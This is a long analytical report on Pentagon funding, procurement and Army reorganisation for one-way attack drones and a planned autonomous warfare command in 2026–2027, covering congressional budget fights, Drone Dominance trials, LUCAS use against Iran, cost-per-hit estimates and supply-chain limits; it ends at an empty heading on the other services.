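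Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said afterwards that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought any smaller bill would have to focus on the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

The White House has accepted that the $350 billion bill will not pass but has kept its overall target of $1.5 trillion. Its budget director, Russ Vought, suggested raising the money "in two chunks", one before this Congress ends and another next year (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, called the target unrealistic.

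The ordinary defence appropriations bill is unfinished too. Senate appropriators published a draft in November that moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request, about a fifth, into regular funding. Drones received a smaller share. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone work, including increases of $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the counter-drone body. Together, those two increases equal less than a tenth of the $53.6 billion.

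The Pentagon is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at last year's level and expires on 11 December. On 8 December House Republicans released a bill to extend it to 19 March 2027, with full-year funding only for Congress, veterans' programmes and military construction, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Senate leaders wanted a larger package that would also include the annual defence policy bill. The policy bill could give AutoWarCom some of its powers, but it would not provide the money to use them.

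Munitions seem to have replaced drones as the Pentagon's most urgent request. Hurst said in early December that the Pentagon needed $45 billion for them in the year-end deal because the Iran war had run down its stocks. Democrats were willing to discuss munitions but wanted to bar spending on offensive operations against Iran.

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Democrats could pass one, but Trump would have to sign it. In practice, any large sum for drones will need votes from both parties. Rogers will also lose his chairmanship, as will Roger Wicker, whose Senate committee wrote the section on a drone command.

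AutoWarCom could survive the change of majority. Tim Kaine and other Democrats have objected mainly to the Iran war and to the size of the defence budget, and Kaine supported the drone command provision. But Democrats will be able to set conditions on the money, and they will probably want more detail than a single line for $53.6 billion.

### What could start by October 2027

If Vought gets a deal in March 2027 that includes the whole $53.6 billion, the Pentagon would have about six months before AutoWarCom's deadline. It could hire permanent civilians, start training courses, lease logistics sites and place large orders for drones that companies already make. At the pace it committed the 2025 reconciliation money, it would have signed contracts for about a quarter of the total, or $13 billion, by October, though many of the drones would arrive later. The command would then be limited less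 by money than by whether it could find trained operators and factories that could deliver on time.

If Congress passed something like the Senate draft and DAWG got only ordinary appropriations, it would have roughly $4 billion, assuming the extra $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon had requested in ordinary money. This is only about 7% of the original request, but nearly 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget. It could pay for a working headquarters, serious testing, the first training courses and some drone purchases, but not also for the planned logistics network and mass production.

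The draft also spreads its drone and counter-drone money across the services, so AutoWarCom would not control the accounts. Owen West, who runs both Project Agincourt and the portfolio manager's office, could still use the manager's powers to direct what the services buy.

The Pentagon could find more money by buying fewer expensive weapons. In June, Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, described this as the fallback. He said the question was how many "exquisite weapons and systems" the department was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). But Hegseth can move only limited sums without approval from Congress, and representatives of the many states with suppliers for a fighter programme will defend it.

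Stopgap continuing resolutions normally forbid the Pentagon to start new programmes or increase production rates. At its 2026 funding level, DAWG would get about $105 million from 1 October to 19 March, less than a single day's funding under the original request.

Much of Project Agincourt's work could still go ahead. Trump could create the command with a small headquarters of officers whom the services already pay. West's office could write technical standards and plan training, and existing drone contracts could continue. The Pentagon could use whatever remains of the 2025 reconciliation money for the purposes Congress set. This might nominally be enough for initial operational capability, but the command would have very few new drones.

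A stopgap can include exceptions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) provides about $8.4 billion towards the year's Virginia-class submarines, including one more than the stopgap would otherwise fund. Congress could make a similar exception for AutoWarCom. Stopgap funding can also last all year, as it did in fiscal 2025, although Congress let the Pentagon start some new programmes that year.

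In early December, Congress will most likely pass a stopgap funding bill that lasts into the new year, and later an ordinary appropriations bill with a few billion dollars for drones. The drone money might then arrive in spring, too late for much of it to reach units by October.

AutoWarCom is due to open on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028, so its first full year depends on a budget that Trump has yet to send to Congress. Lawmakers rarely finish the defence bill by 1 October. If they pass another stopgap and AutoWarCom has received no funding of its own for fiscal 2027, its headquarters could count as a new activity, which stopgaps generally bar. A small sum for the command in the 2027 appropriations bill might therefore do more to help it open on time than another promise of $50 billion.

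## How the Pentagon plans to buy millions of one-way attack drones

Two weeks after announcing AutoWarCom, Hegseth gave a rough idea of how many drones he wants. At an Army conference in Washington on 14 October 2026, he spoke of "dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", with millions to follow, Oliverio reported.

Hegseth did not explain what he meant by "this year". He can hardly have meant calendar 2026, because only eleven weeks of it remained and the Pentagon's main programme for buying small attack drones had ordered, or planned to order, about 90,000 of them. Manufacturers had delivered far fewer. Fiscal 2027 fits better, since it had begun two weeks earlier and the programme should hold at least one more large buying round before that fiscal year ends. Even so, "dealing with" could include drones that the Pentagon has ordered but not yet received. Hegseth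 was also asking for roughly $50 billion from a bill that Congress will not pass, so his numbers are best read as a goal.

The term "one-way attack drone" covers two kinds of weapon. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a quadcopter that costs a few thousand dollars and flies perhaps 10 or 15 km. A nearby soldier steers it through video goggles. The other kind is a small propeller aircraft, like the Shahed, that costs tens of thousands of dollars and flies hundreds of kilometres. The American version is the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS).

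A million quadcopters would cost $2.3 billion at the Pentagon's eventual target price of $2,300 each, while a million LUCAS drones at $35,000 each would cost $35 billion, about twice what the Pentagon unsuccessfully requested for buying drones of every kind. If the United States ever buys millions of drones, nearly all will have to be small quadcopters.

### How Drone Dominance works

Drone Dominance is Hegseth's programme for buying small one-way attack drones. West and Metz (2026) told senators in February, in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, that it would spend $1.1 billion over 18 months, through four open competitions, and buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The money comes from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the programme can continue without the bill that failed this year. Owen West now leads Project Agincourt, and Travis Metz is filling in for him at DIU.

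Each round of the competition starts with a trial called a Gauntlet. Manufacturers bring their drones to an Army base, military operators fly them on set missions, and officials publish a ranking. The top companies get orders, and the highest scorers get the largest ones. Each new round has a harder test, a bigger total order, fewer winners and a lower target price. Companies that do badly in one round can enter the next.

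The first Gauntlet ran from 18 February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Operators had only two hours of training on each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The short training made the test sensible, because the Pentagon wants to give these drones to ordinary infantry, and a drone that only an expert could fly would have scored badly.

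Information about the scoring is less complete. According to an anonymous website that tracks the programme, one mission tested whether a drone kept its link to the pilot through the walls of buildings, companies earned bonus points if they could show a live warhead, and a final adjustment reflected the operators' opinions. The British firm Skycutter came first with 99.3 points. Another winner, Ukrainian Defense Drones, came sixth with 72.9, DroneXL (2026) reported.

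Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber drone can trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to its pilot. The cable is immune to radio jamming but can snag or break. Skycutter developed the drone with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, and the two companies then redesigned it without Chinese parts to meet the programme's rules, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

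For the second round, 49 manufacturers took part in a qualifying trial in Michigan in June, and 19 qualified, according to sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026). The second Gauntlet followed in late summer at Fort Carson, Colorado. It ranked companies separately for "deep strike" and close-quarters fighting, with five places in each. Neros, of California, placed in both, so nine companies won.

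| Round | Trial | Winners | Drones | Target price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–March 2026 | 11 companies | About 30,000 | About $5,000 |
| 2 | Late summer 2026 | 9 companies | About 60,000 | Lower |
| 3 | About early 2027 | Fewer | Most or all of the rest, with round 4 | Lower still |
| 4 | About six months after round 3 | 3 to 5 companies | Most or all of the rest, with round 3 | Possibly $2,300 |

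The programme also added an extra trial, Gauntlet 2.5, for drones that drop bombs. Officials planned to start it in October.

The planned total has varied. Early announcements promised about 340,000 drones, and FLYING's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* still gave that number. West and Metz promised senators "over 200,000", which is compatible with 340,000 but much easier to reach. At $1.1 billion, 340,000 drones would cost about $3,200 each and 200,000 would cost $5,500 each. The higher figure is more than the first-round price, so it would not deliver the savings that the programme is supposed to produce.

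Some of the $1.1 billion may pay for trials, spare parts and control equipment, which would explain part of this. Or West and Metz may have been cautious, in which case the programme will buy well over 200,000 drones. DIU says the second-round drones are cheaper than the first, but it hasn't said by how much.

### Ordered, delivered and used

Claims about the American drone build-up often mix up drones the Pentagon has ordered, drones it has received and drones troops have fired.

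| | Small drones from Drone Dominance | One-way attack drones for Central Command |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 22,320 by August 2026, with about 60,000 more planned | Not public |
| Delivered | 13,440 by 25 August | More than 1,300 in 2026, as of 4 November |
| Used in combat | None announced | Yes, in numbers that remain secret |

The first-round winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, they had delivered about 60%. Roblin (2026) found from the programme's online tracker that only three of the eleven companies had finished (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Neros delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and got a bonus order for 2,000 more. Perennial Autonomy, which had taken over another winner's place, had no deliveries listed.

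The 13,440 drones counted as delivered included some that soldiers could not yet fly. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, Ukrainian Defense Drones and ModalAI, another Californian company, as awaiting inspection. The Pentagon may have found faults, or the paperwork may have been slow.

The tracker also lists 22,320 drones, fewer than the 30,000 that the Pentagon said in June it was already receiving, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). The Pentagon may have reserved some of the 30,000 for companies that delivered early, because it had promised them extra orders.

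Soldiers have started training with drones of this class. A photograph in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* shows an infantry platoon in Washington state flying a Neros Archer into a target during a live-fire exercise in May. The Pentagon is still far from having hundreds of thousands of these drones in units that know how to use them.

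### LUCAS in the war with Iran

LUCAS began as a practice target that the Arizona company SpektreWorks copied from the Shahed to give American air defence crews realistic training. The military then realised that it could put a warhead in the copy. On 3 December 2025 Central Command announced its first squadron of LUCAS drones, under a new unit named Task Force Scorpion Strike (CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025)). The task force had about two dozen troops, according to The Jerusalem Post.

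The military used LUCAS drones in combat within three months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the American military calls Operation Epic Fury, and Central Command said it had fired the drones in the opening strikes. An official refused to tell Defense One (2026) how many. Army Recognition, relying on open reporting, wrote that troops launched them from the ground at fixed targets, including command posts, air defences and launch sites for missiles and drones. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, answered "Good ones" when a reporter asked what the drones had hit (TWZ), and the command has not published a list of targets.

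A spokesman confirmed a second use on the night of 6 April, again without giving numbers. Cooper said at the time that "hundreds" of American drones were taking part in the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026) made clear that this figure covered drones of every type, in the air, at sea, under water and on the ground, and was not a count of LUCAS strikes.

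The stock of one-way attack drones was small, although Cooper also spoke of "countless" drones. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* noted that numbers were limited because LUCAS had entered service only in 2025. American forces used some 2,000 munitions in the first four days, and LUCAS was probably a small share of them.

The best official number came on 4 November, when the Pentagon announced that the unmanned systems portfolio manager had supplied Central Command with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones this year. Seapower Magazine reprinted the release as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Most of the 25,000 systems in the headline are for stopping enemy drones. The Pentagon also credits the portfolio manager with the whole year's deliveries, although Hegseth created the office only at the end of June.

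Iran says it has shot down at least two LUCAS drones, one in July and one over the port of Bandar Abbas on 25 October. Its state broadcaster published a photograph of wreckage from the second. The United States had not confirmed that loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reported it. One-way drones never come back, so a few losses reveal little about how well they work. The share that reached their targets would be more informative, but neither government has released it.

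### What a hit costs

Cheap drones save money only if enough of them hit their targets. The expected cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by its chance of hitting. If a $5,000 quadcopter hits one time in five, each hit takes five drones on average and costs $25,000.

The prices below come from the Pentagon's plans and from Military Times (2026), which put LUCAS at about $35,000. The chances of a hit are assumptions, because the Pentagon has published no hit rates for either weapon.

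| Drone and conditions | Price | Assumed chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, light jamming | $5,000 | 1 in 5 | $25,000 |
| Quadcopter at the eventual target price, light jamming | $2,300 | 1 in 5 | $11,500 |
| Quadcopter, heavy jamming | $5,000 | 1 in 20 | $100,000 |
| LUCAS, weak air defences | $35,000 | 1 in 2 | $70,000 |
| LUCAS, strong air defences | $35,000 | 1 in 10 | $350,000 |

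Drone Dominance aims to cut the price of a quadcopter by a bit more than half. If enemy jamming cut the drone's hit rate from one in five to one in eleven, each hit would cost about as much as before. The Pentagon can negotiate the price years ahead, but the hit rate depends on jammers the enemy may have bought only a month earlier. That is a good reason to pay extra for a drone that resists jamming. If a fibre-optic cable raised the price from $5,000 to $8,000 but kept the hit rate at one in five, where a radio-controlled drone managed one in twenty, a hit would cost $40,000 instead of $100,000.

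The second Gauntlet was supposed to include jamming of both radio links and satellite navigation, but the results reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) are about distance. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, and all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 km. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of drones reached 10 km.

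This is a big improvement, and it lowers the cost per drone that arrives at its target. With first-round drones, the Pentagon would have spent about $21,000 for each one that arrived at a target 10 km away ($5,000 divided by 0.24). This is an upper limit, because in practice a unit would stop using the models that fell short. A drone that arrives still has to find and hit the target.

Most of the millions of drones the Pentagon plans to buy can't reach distant targets, however low their price. A quadcopter with a range of 15 km is a weapon for soldiers on the same battlefield as the enemy. It was no use for striking Iran from across the Gulf, and it would be little use to Admiral Paparo in the Pacific. LUCAS has a reported range of about 800 km, so it can carry out these longer-range strikes.

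Warhead size also affects the cost of destroying a target. A quadcopter carries a few kilograms of explosive at most, so one hit may not be enough. If a tank takes three hits to destroy, the cost rises from $25,000 to $75,000, which is still far less than the several million dollars the tank is worth.

The case for using LUCAS against large buildings is much weaker. The drone weighs about 80 kg at take-off and reportedly carries up to 18 kg of explosive, while a Tomahawk cruise missile carries a warhead of about 450 kg and costs more than $2 million. Delivering the same weight would take 25 LUCAS drones, which cost $875,000. If only half got through, it would take 50 drones and cost $1.75 million, close to the price of the missile. And 25 small explosions on the roof of a bunker would do less damage than one large explosion inside it.

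On the other hand, 25 drones can attack 25 separate radars or parked launchers, and a Tomahawk can't. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the Center for a New American Security, also told Task & Purpose that LUCAS can loiter and strike at a suitable moment. LUCAS suits soft, scattered targets, but the Pentagon would still need missiles for hardened ones.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The defender's cost of shooting down one drone is likewise the price of an interceptor divided by its chance of success. The Patriot air defence system's PAC-3 missile costs about $4 million, according to Military Times. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the cost ratio is 114 to 1 in Iran's favour if every missile hits, and twice that if the crew fires two at each drone to be safe.

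The 114-to-1 ratio is a worst case, because American forces also have weapons designed to stop drones. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* lists the Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors and the APKWS laser-guided rocket. An APKWS costs tens of thousands of dollars. If each one cost $30,000 and three in five hit, destroying a Shahed would cost an average of $50,000, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to 1.

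*U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back ‘40 Years’* reports that American and allied forces intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones during Epic Fury. Using one PAC-3 per drone would have cost $24 billion and used up roughly ten years of recent production, so they must have intercepted most of the drones with something cheaper.

A defender can also be right to fire a missile that costs more than the drone it destroys. One Iranian drone attack killed six American service members, and others destroyed radar systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a radar worth hundreds of millions of dollars or a building full of people. Running out of missiles is the bigger problem, because even a country that can borrow more money during a war has to wait for new PAC-3s to be built.

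Cooper told senators in May that the United States had "flipped the cost curve in many ways" (Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*). He said this was because American forces had stopped using their most expensive defences on cheap drones, and Iran now had to use costly weapons to stop American one-way drones. He also said that Iran had moved from $35,000 drones to jet-powered ones with better sensors.

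His argument makes sense, but he gave little data to check it against. Whether the cost curve has flipped depends on what Iran fires at a LUCAS and how often it hits. If Iran uses guided missiles, the United States is probably winning the exchange. If it uses old anti-aircraft guns, it may be stopping $35,000 drones with a few thousand dollars' worth of shells. Costlier Iranian drones would improve the defender's cost ratio on paper even if the defence had not changed, and they would likely be harder to shoot down.

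In its November release, the Pentagon made a looser version of the same claim, that its cheap drones were "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio" in America's favour. Its evidence was that the drones replace American munitions costing millions of dollars. That describes a saving, possibly a large one, but the release gave no figures for what Iran spent in return.

### Motors, batteries and magnets

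Roblin attributes the slow deliveries mainly to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with key components from China and a few other "covered" countries. The companies can assemble quadcopters quickly and cheaply, but they struggle to find enough permitted motors, batteries, sensors, chips, navigation units and speed controllers (the circuits that tell each motor how fast to turn). China makes most of the world's supply of many of these parts, at prices others can't yet match.

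The programme is tightening its rules on drone parts as its orders grow. West and Metz said they expected to exclude any drone with motors or batteries from covered countries starting in the second round. In April the programme published a further plan to phase in limits on magnets, circuit boards, semiconductors and germanium, a metal used in the lenses of thermal cameras.

A quadcopter has four motors, so an order for 60,000 quadcopters requires 240,000 motors, and an order for a million would require four million. Each motor contains a ring of small, powerful magnets, typically 14, made with rare-earth metals. China produces about 90% of these magnets and has already restricted their export. A company that buys American motors may therefore still depend on China for the magnets inside them. This is presumably why the April plan went beyond what the law requires.

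The Pentagon expected the shortage. West and Metz warned senators that the first order might strain suppliers, and said that two Pentagon offices that invest in industry would deal with the gaps the order exposed. Roblin argues that the programme was partly designed to cause the shortage, since nobody builds a motor factory without customers. This is a reasonable strategy for a country at peace, because late deliveries do little harm and a new factory lasts for decades, but it makes the delivery dates hard to believe.

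From early March to late August, the first-round winners delivered about 2,400 drones a month. To reach 200,000 by January 2028, the programme would need to average roughly 11,500 a month from then on, nearly five times as many. Delivering a million a year would take about 83,000 a month, or 35 times as many. American companies also sell drones through other contracts, so total national output is higher than 2,400 a month, but probably far less than 35 times as high.

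Ukraine passed that level some time ago. Skycutter, SkyFall's business partner, told Axios that SkyFall alone makes 123,000 drones a month. As a partner, Skycutter may be overstating the figure, but even at half that rate SkyFall could have filled the whole first-round order in under two weeks. Ukraine and Russia both need huge numbers of drones and make them with cheap Chinese parts. Roblin estimates their combined output at many millions a year. Some of the American programme's winners are trying to bring in Ukrainian experience, and DroneXL reported that the Ukrainian companies in line for orders had committed to manufacturing in the United States.

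For larger drones, the comparison with Iran is less clear. Military Times cited reports that Iran was producing 10,000 Shaheds a month when the war began. Defense One reported that sanctions and other problems limited its output, and months of bombing have presumably reduced it since. Still, if Iran was making even a quarter of the reported number, it produced more Shaheds in a month than the total number of one-way attack drones Central Command had received by early November.

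The Pentagon is looking for ways to build LUCAS drones more quickly and closer to where they will be used. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reported that a company called Machina had a $9 million contract to demonstrate that its robots could build the drone at remote sites, in factories that fit inside shipping containers. Even if the demonstration succeeds, the factories will still need engines, electronics and explosives shipped to them.

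### Drones that go out of date

Ukraine can buy millions of drones because it uses them within weeks. The United States isn't fighting such a war, so most of the drones it bought would go into storage. Their batteries would lose capacity and, more importantly, the enemy's jammers would keep improving while they sat there.

The Gauntlets have already shown how fast this happens. Most first-round drones failed to reach 10 km. About six months later, every model in the second round's long-distance test reached 15 km. But at the end of August, companies were still delivering thousands of first-round quadcopters to the Pentagon while their replacements flew at Fort Carson.

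The Pentagon plans to buy the drones in batches. The Department of War describes the programme as a shift from multi-year purchases to "six-month sprints", each with a new competition and harder conditions. Winning companies also work with military test units and change their designs every few weeks or months. If a design fails against a new jammer, the Pentagon loses one batch of drones rather than the entire stock.

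Buying in batches works best when the batches are small and arrive quickly, but the programme's second order is about twice as large as the first was supposed to be, and later ones may be larger still. If 60,000 drones take ten months to deliver and their radio link works for six months, the last 24,000 or so will be out of date when they arrive.

Major General Marks, who ran DAWG, told senators that his group would keep improving its drones but also stay disciplined about "locking in the most effective capabilities". These aims conflict. Keeping the same design makes drones cheaper to produce and lets troops get better by practising with the same model, but a drone that never changes is the easiest kind to jam.

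Units could reduce this problem by storing airframes and fitting current electronics before use, if the radio, camera and software are easy to replace. The rest of a quadcopter ages slowly, and its frame and motors will fly as well in 2029 as they do now. Old drones are also good enough for training, which will destroy many of them if the army wants hundreds of thousands of soldiers to be able to fly them.

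The Pentagon could also store fewer drones and keep more factories ready to build them. A country able to make 80,000 up-to-date quadcopters a month would be better prepared than one with a million old ones in a warehouse. But keeping those factories open would take steady yearly orders, not the one-time investment that Hegseth wants.

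## What the Army and the other services are changing

The people who fly the Pentagon's drones, repair them and decide when to use them belong to the services. On 14 October 2026 Hegseth, Owen West and the service secretaries discussed AutoWarCom at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a Washington conference and trade show where the Army makes many of its main announcements.

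Hegseth promised that every service would set up a component command for AutoWarCom, Myers and Tucker reported. "The services are not fighting us on this concept. They believe in it," he told the audience, according to IANS's *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (2026).

Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, said the Army was working to give technology developers more access to military test sites and to improve its training in robotics. Small drone companies need that access because they can't lawfully jam radio signals or set off warheads on their own land. Other leaders talked about autonomous aircraft and uncrewed vessels, but IANS, an Indian news agency, reported no dates, numbers or named units from them.

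### Telle's memo

The Army had the most to announce because Telle had already ordered it to reorganise. On 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech at Quantico, he signed a memo with four main orders, which Demarest was the first to report and which Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, described in more detail:

- The Army's vice chief of staff is to establish the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM.
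- Army planners are to work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing kinds of unit.
- The Army's head of weapons buying is to put one office, under a "portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy", in charge of buying the priority systems.
- Personnel officials are to add jobs for two kinds of drone and robotics specialist, coded 15X and 390A, to all the units that could use them.

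Telle didn't say who would lead FASCOM, where it would be or when it would open. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, gave some of these details at AUSA on 13 October. He converted an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, into FASCOM and said a three-star general would lead it, though the Army didn't name one (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). The Army had activated Futures and Concepts Command only eight months earlier, in February.

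Converting an existing headquarters is quick and needs few extra people, but it makes FASCOM an unusual candidate for a component command. The Pacific Fleet brings ships and crews to Indo-Pacific Command, whereas FASCOM inherits research laboratories, the Army's medical research command and a headquarters that runs experiments. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) nevertheless describes it as the Army's component under AutoWarCom. That would suit a joint command that mainly develops drones and tactics for others, but a command meant to fight would need a component more like the Pacific Fleet.

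The order on buying may be harder to carry out than it looks. The new executive is supposed to have sole authority over the Army's priority autonomous systems, but West, as the Pentagon's unmanned systems portfolio manager, can already direct most of the services' drone purchases. A mine-clearing robot, for example, would probably fall under both offices. The Army executive would presumably run the contract, and West's office would decide whether the robot was ready for mass production.

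The Army has a third office in this field, set up earlier in 2026 to handle "mission autonomy" under Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reported that the Army had found two offices managing its ground robots and two more managing its aircraft. Gibbs's office was meant to combine that work. The Army created the new executive to put one person in charge, but so far this has added another office. Scanlon noted that neither the memo nor the Army's press release explained whether Gibbs's office would move under the new executive.

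### What an autonomous unit would do

Telle's six kinds of unit roughly match the formations that LaNeve told FASCOM to develop:

| Kind of unit | What the Army wants to add |
|---|---|
| Aviation | Helicopters paired with drones, so that crews can find targets beyond the horizon, and units for aerial surveillance |
| Armour | Robotic combat vehicles and armoured reconnaissance |
| Fires (artillery, rockets and missiles) | Launchers that need no crew aboard |
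| Sustainment | Uncrewed boats that carry supplies |
| Engineers | Machines that break through minefields and other obstacles |
| Training | Not announced |

FASCOM is to start at the level of the corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions and tens of thousands of soldiers. "This goes beyond drones," LaNeve said. The size of a corps explains why the machines in the table are mostly large. An infantry platoon can carry its own quadcopters, but only a much bigger formation has a use for robot boats or missile launchers.

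Breaching a minefield is the clearest example of what such a unit might do. When tanks have to cross one under fire, artillery first pins down the defenders while smoke hides the crossing point. Engineers then drive to the edge of the minefield, fire a rocket that pulls a long hose of explosive across it, and detonate the hose. A vehicle with a plough pushes aside any remaining mines. The defenders have usually aimed their weapons at the minefield in advance, so the engineers who go first have one of the most dangerous jobs in ground combat.

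In an autonomous breaching company, robots could carry the smoke, the explosive hose and the plough, while the engineers supervised from vehicles a kilometre or two back. Small drones could look for the guns covering the minefield. The company would still need plenty of soldiers, to reload and repair the robots and to tow away the one that breaks down in the middle of the lane. (This is only a sketch. In October an Army spokesman said that details of FASCOM's structure and mission would come later.)

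The Army already had an experimental robotics platoon before FASCOM. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* connects the platoon's work with the slogan "No blood for first contact", meaning that a robot should be the first to meet the enemy. A second slogan in the article is that machines will not replace humans.

The Army also tried building a battalion around drones but has already given that up. In January 2026 it formed a "drone assault battalion" from about 600 soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe, according to GovCon Wire's *Army Drone Battalion to Refocus on Airborne Infantry Role*. The battalion was meant to turn lessons from Ukraine into drone and ground-robot tactics that an ordinary brigade could use. A few of its soldiers went to Kyiv to meet Ukrainian drone commanders, and others trained alongside Ukrainian operators at NATO exercises.

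In August the Army announced that its experimental drone battalion in Europe would return to being parachute infantry after one more exercise, Saber Junction in Germany (Sampson (2026), in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*). LaNeve had ordered a "back-to-basics" approach that stressed small-unit tactics and individual soldiers' readiness. Less than two months later he announced a command to create more autonomous units.

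These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The battalion was an experiment, and the Army said it would use the results to design future units. An infantry brigade short of a battalion also has a real problem. But the Army dispersed the battalion's drone role before it had a permanent unit to take over, and soldiers who stop flying lose the skill fairly quickly. At AUSA, LaNeve assured companies that "we are not walking away from modernization" (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*).

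Another approach is to put specialists inside ordinary units. The 3rd Infantry Division tested teams that each concentrated on one kind of drone or one electronic threat, according to Task & Purpose. A brigade with its own specialists keeps its drones if a separate drone unit closes. But it may be slower to discover tactics that only work with many drones at once, which a dedicated battalion has time to try.

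### The machines are late too

Telle wants the Army to prioritise these systems and field them by the end of fiscal 2028, on 30 September 2028. This looks optimistic given the Army's recent record with ground robots. It wound down its main Robotic Combat Vehicle programme because the vehicle cost too much and, according to Gibbs, seemed unlikely to survive against small attack drones. He now favours "trivial mass", his term for large numbers of robots cheap enough to lose.

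The autonomous missile launcher is also behind schedule. The Army had expected to award two contracts for it by the end of 2025. That December, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that officials instead hoped three or four companies would show prototypes around July 2026, after which the Army might sign 18-month prototyping deals. On that schedule, the prototype work would end in about January 2028, leaving the Army about nine months to choose a launcher, build it and train a unit on it before Telle's deadline. The Army could probably field a handful for an experimental unit, but equipping all four of its active corps would take longer.

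Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, was more optimistic. "If a Coco robot can make its way and deliver goods", he said, "surely your Army can figure this out" (Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026)). Coco makes small robots that deliver takeaway meals along city pavements. The comparison partly holds, since a supply robot on a military base also has to avoid people and potholes. But an enemy may jam a military robot's navigation or mine its route, and the robot may not be able to stop and call for help as a delivery robot can.

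### Drone jobs and drone schools

The 15X and 390A codes existed before Telle's memo. A 15X is an enlisted soldier who operates tactical drones. A 390A is a robotics technician with the rank of warrant officer, which is for technical experts and sits between enlisted soldiers and ordinary officers. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* that the technicians will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems. The first group graduated in early October, and some will go to the experimental units that FASCOM supports.

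Army special forces have taken a leading role in this training. Major General Jason Slider, who runs their school, said the technicians learn to adapt a robot to the mission, the enemy and the terrain (*Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026*, a digest by Newsroom America). If a technician had the parts and permission to install them, he could change a jammed radio in the field, and the unit would not have to send a request to Washington.

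Telle's order adds jobs to the documents that list the soldiers each unit should have, but it doesn't supply the soldiers to fill them. If the Army added ten drone operator jobs to each of 200 battalions, for example, it would need 2,000 trained soldiers, more than three times as many as it put into the drone battalion. Until the schools train enough operators, the jobs will stay empty or commanders will fill them with soldiers who have shown a talent for flying drones.

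In February the Army also ran a three-week pilot course at Fort Benning for leaders of units with robots and drones, which ended with students planning an operation as company commanders, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*. At AUSA the Army named Fort Rucker in Alabama, home of its helicopter training, as its centre of excellence for autonomous aircraft.

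Task Force Easy, the team for small attack drones and ground robots, is forming a training group. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Colonel Michael Penn, the task force's commander, said the group would define tactics and standards and help the Army's combat training centres evaluate new equipment. Of the present situation, he said, "We're slower, less effective." The task force also leads the early work on Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to get drones to work together near the front, which Replicator's managers had also struggled to do.

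*Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges* (2026) also partly supports Penn's account of what happened to DAWG, his task force's former parent. Like Penn, it reported that a new autonomous warfare task force had absorbed DAWG, but it placed the task force inside Special Operations Command, while Penn said the task force reported to the portfolio manager. Both could be right, because Hegseth's June memo changed DAWG's reporting line but left its staff where they were.

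### The Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force

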